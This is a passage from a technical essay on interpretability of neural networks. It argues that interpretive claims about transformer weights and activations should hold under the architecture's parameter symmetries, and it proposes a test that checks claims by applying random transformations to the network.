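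| Vectors | Allowed changes | Still meaningful | Not meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | rotations and reflections | sums, angles, relative lengths | single coordinates |
| Queries in a head without RoPE | any invertible matrix | sums, whether one vector is a combination of others | lengths, angles, single coordinates |
| Activations of relu units | reordering, positive rescaling | whether a unit is active, the ratio of its activations on two inputs | which of two units is more active |
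| Activations of tanh units | reordering, sign flips | the size of each activation | the sign of each activation |

Jacobs also argues that quantities that are not invariant can explain things. The curl of an electrostatic field is always zero, so a charge carried around a closed path gains no energy. This is a mathematical theorem if the field is the gradient of a potential, but it is a brute fact in a theory that mentions only the field. Attention heads provide a close parallel. The query–key product of a GPT-2 head is a 768-by-768 matrix with a rank of at most 64. The product alone does not explain the low rank, but the factors W_Q and W_K do, because queries and keys have only 64 coordinates.

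March warns that invariance is not sufficient, since a statement may be invariant only because some equivalent structures were left out. The philosopher John Earman described a spacetime by a class of interchangeable geometrical structures, all of them flat. "Spacetime is flat" is true for every member of the class, but only because Earman left out non-flat structures that could have served equally well. François and Ravera make a similar mistake when they list only rotations among the symmetries of an attention head. "These two queries have the same length" then holds in every version of the head related by a rotation, although other invertible matrices would make it false.

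### Whether enough is left to interpret

Jacobs notes that the more symmetries a theory has, the fewer invariant quantities it has. Wentworth argues that under arbitrary changes of coordinates, little more than ranks and topology remains invariant. If interpretive claims were restricted to these, most interpretability work would have to stop.

The symmetries of real architectures are much smaller. In GPT-2, the symmetries of the attention heads account for about 1 percent of the parameters. But this percentage is a poor measure of how much a researcher loses by restricting claims to invariant quantities. In a model like the smallest GPT-2, rotations of the residual stream account for less than a quarter of 1 percent of the parameters, yet they rule out treating any claim about a single coordinate of the stream as a claim about how the network computes.

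The number of symmetries something has also doesn't measure how much structure it has. In *What Do Privileged Coordinates Tell Us About Structure?*, Barrett and Manchak consider a spacetime in which no region has the same geometry as any other. Its only symmetry leaves everything in place, so adding a field adds structure but can't reduce the number of symmetries. Similarly, if no two units of a layer have the same weights, any reordering of the units moves some weights. Labeling each unit with its position in memory therefore removes no symmetry from the layer, but it adds information that is irrelevant to the computation.

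We can therefore better judge whether enough is left by looking at the claims researchers want to make. The restriction permits claims about which inputs activate a relu unit, what a head attends to, and how strongly one unit's output feeds another, but it rules out claims about the lengths of queries or the raw size of a weight in a relu layer.

### When another process uses the weights

The effects of pruning, rounding and further training all depend on the coordinates used for a network's parameters. For example, equivalent versions of a model can perform differently once their weights are rounded to 4 bits. Some people defend coordinate-dependent quantities as meaningful by quoting Richard Feynman, who called a field real if we must specify it at a particle's position to predict the particle's motion. By an analogous standard, the weights are real because the next step of gradient descent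 depends on their stored values.

*Architecture Before the Formula* makes the same point about learned features. Two networks can compute the same function, or let later layers recover the same information from their activations, and still develop differently during further training. In one attention model it analyses, two measurements of what later layers can recover are together enough to predict how both will change during training, but one alone is not.

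A similar objection arises in physics, where Luc reports that some authors describe cases in which models related by a symmetry differ physically. An optimiser is like the wire that runs into Faraday's vessel, because it compares the weights with something that did not change with them.

This is compatible with the rule, but it shows that researchers have to specify which operations a claim covers. Each operation has its own group of changes that leave its result the same. The table lists these groups for the queries and keys of a head without RoPE, where A multiplies W_Q and A⁻ᵀ multiplies W_K.

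| Operation | Choices of A that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Running the network | any invertible matrix |
| Removing the whole head | any invertible matrix |
| Removing one inner coordinate from queries and keys | reorderings and rescalings of the coordinates |
| Training with gradient descent | rotations and reflections |
| Training with Adam | reorderings and sign flips |
| Rounding to a grid symmetric around zero, with one scale per matrix | reorderings and sign flips |

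The claim "this head's query–key product will change more than that one's in the next step of Adam" can therefore be a good one, provided it is about the network together with its optimiser. It would be a mistake to read it as a claim about what the heads contribute to the present output.

### Where the computation is cut

*Architecture Before the Formula* raises a different problem, which is that we have to separate a step of a computation from what comes before and after to interpret it, and the result depends on where we make the cuts. Moving a cut can shift a layer from the part of the network that uses a representation to the part that produces one.

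Suppose a model must keep two numbers, u and v. In one version, token 1's vector encodes both. In another, token 1's vector contains u and token 2's contains v. A later step that reads only token 1 can recover v only in the first version, but an attention head that reads both tokens can recover it in either. The paper proves that in such cases the earlier steps determine whether two kinds of later step are equivalent, even though no information is lost. So we can't say what a step can do without specifying the steps around it.

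The symmetry group also depends on where in the network a vector is read. A value vector W_V y is expressed in a head's internal coordinates, and changing those coordinates by an invertible matrix B can change the angles between value vectors. The head then writes W_O W_V y to the residual stream, where B has no effect and rotations preserve angles. It is therefore meaningful to claim that a head's outputs for two words are orthogonal, but not that their value vectors are.

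This does not make interpretation arbitrary. *Architecture Before the Formula* accepts that no cut is right for every question, but points out that the equivalences follow mathematically once we have chosen the steps and a standard of comparison. It also requires that the process we are modelling really has the intermediate state at the cut. For example, the two-unit network's function equals 3.5x + 2.5|x|, but neither unit computes |x|, so it would be wrong to say that the network first takes the absolute value of its input.

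### Interpretability defined by other symmetries

A position paper from January 2026 also connects interpretability with symmetries, but it means something else by the word. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose to define interpretability by four symmetries between a model and a human user:

- The user can predict the model's outputs by simulating it.
- The model keeps only the information that the task needs.
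- A translation between the model's concepts and the user's preserves their meaning. Translating "black" as "noir" is acceptable, but translating it as "un" is not.
- The model belongs to a class that the user can reason about, such as linear models.

These are requirements that a model can fail, whereas a parameter symmetry follows from the architecture and holds whether or not anyone understands the network. Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change the outputs, so it can't change whether a user can predict them. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) also builds on symmetries, but its transformations act on the representation a model receives as input, not on the model's parameters. Its example is f(z) = |z|, which gives the same output for z and −z.

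*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the proposal of Barbiero and colleagues as follows: if two internal descriptions are transformations of each other and lead to the same behaviour, any difference between their explanations comes from the interpreter's choice of description. This would fit parameter symmetries better than the original wording. The paper objects that symmetries chosen to suit humans may cause researchers to overlook structure that affects the model's behaviour. This matters less for parameter symmetries, since the architecture determines them. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) adds that the proposal's four symmetries are hard to apply to existing black-box models, which may not satisfy them.

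### A test for claims

The corrected rule leads to a test that researchers can run on a trained network. It extends Kim's audit from gradient scores to claims of any kind:

1. **Name the group.** Write the claim as a complete sentence, say which part of the computation and which operations it covers, and list the changes of the weights that should make no difference to it.
2. **Transform the network.** Apply a random member of the group and check that the outputs stay the same up to rounding error.
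3. **Recompute.** Repeat the whole measurement on the new weights, including the training of any probe and the choice of any threshold.
4. **Compare the conclusions.** The numbers may change, as long as the claim is still true or still false.

One clear disagreement is enough to reject a claim. Agreement is weaker evidence, because another transformation in the group might still change the conclusion, so it helps to include extreme transformations. Researchers should also repeat the measurement without transforming the network, to avoid attributing chance variation to the coordinates. For example, two sparse autoencoders can differ even when they are trained on the same activations.

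The table applies the test to five sample claims.

| Claim | Group | Result | Version that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| These three heads matter most, because their weight gradients are largest | rescaling of queries and keys in each head | fails | removing any one of these heads changes the outputs more than removing any other head |
| Coordinate 447 of the residual stream stands for sentiment | rotations of the stream | fails | some direction in the stream separates positive from negative texts |
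| Some relu unit is active for dogs but not for cats | reordering and positive rescaling | passes | the same claim |
| This head treats two words alike, because the cosine of their queries is high | any invertible A, without RoPE | fails | the head gives similar scores to every key for both words |
| This layer loses little accuracy when rounded to 4 bits | rotations of the stream | can fail | this layer, as stored, loses little accuracy |

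Kim's audits of gradient scores already provide the result for the first claim. The audits covered only changes of scale, so a study that relies on balanced gradients instead should also test general invertible matrices.

The second claim fails as a statement about how the network computes, but it could still be true and interesting as a statement about training, because Adam can make single coordinates special. Researchers who mean it this way should say so and require invariance only under the smaller group of reorderings and sign flips.

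The third claim passes only if "active" means that the activation is above zero, or above some fraction of the unit's own maximum. If the threshold were 1 for every unit, rescaling could move any active unit's activation above or below it. Even if the claim passes, the function may not determine whether it is true, since an equivalent network on another orbit may have no such unit.

In the fourth claim, stretching one query coordinate can change the cosine a lot, but the scores stay the same because the matching key coordinate shrinks by the same factor. We can still get a single number by multiplying each query by W_Kᵀ and taking the cosine between the resulting residual stream vectors, which don't depend on A.

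The fifth claim is about the weights as stored in a particular file, which may be exactly what someone storing the model needs to know. A rotation of the weights can change the effect of rounding, so the result can't show that the layer's task is easy or that its features are robust. Anyone who rotates the weights before storing them has to measure the loss again.
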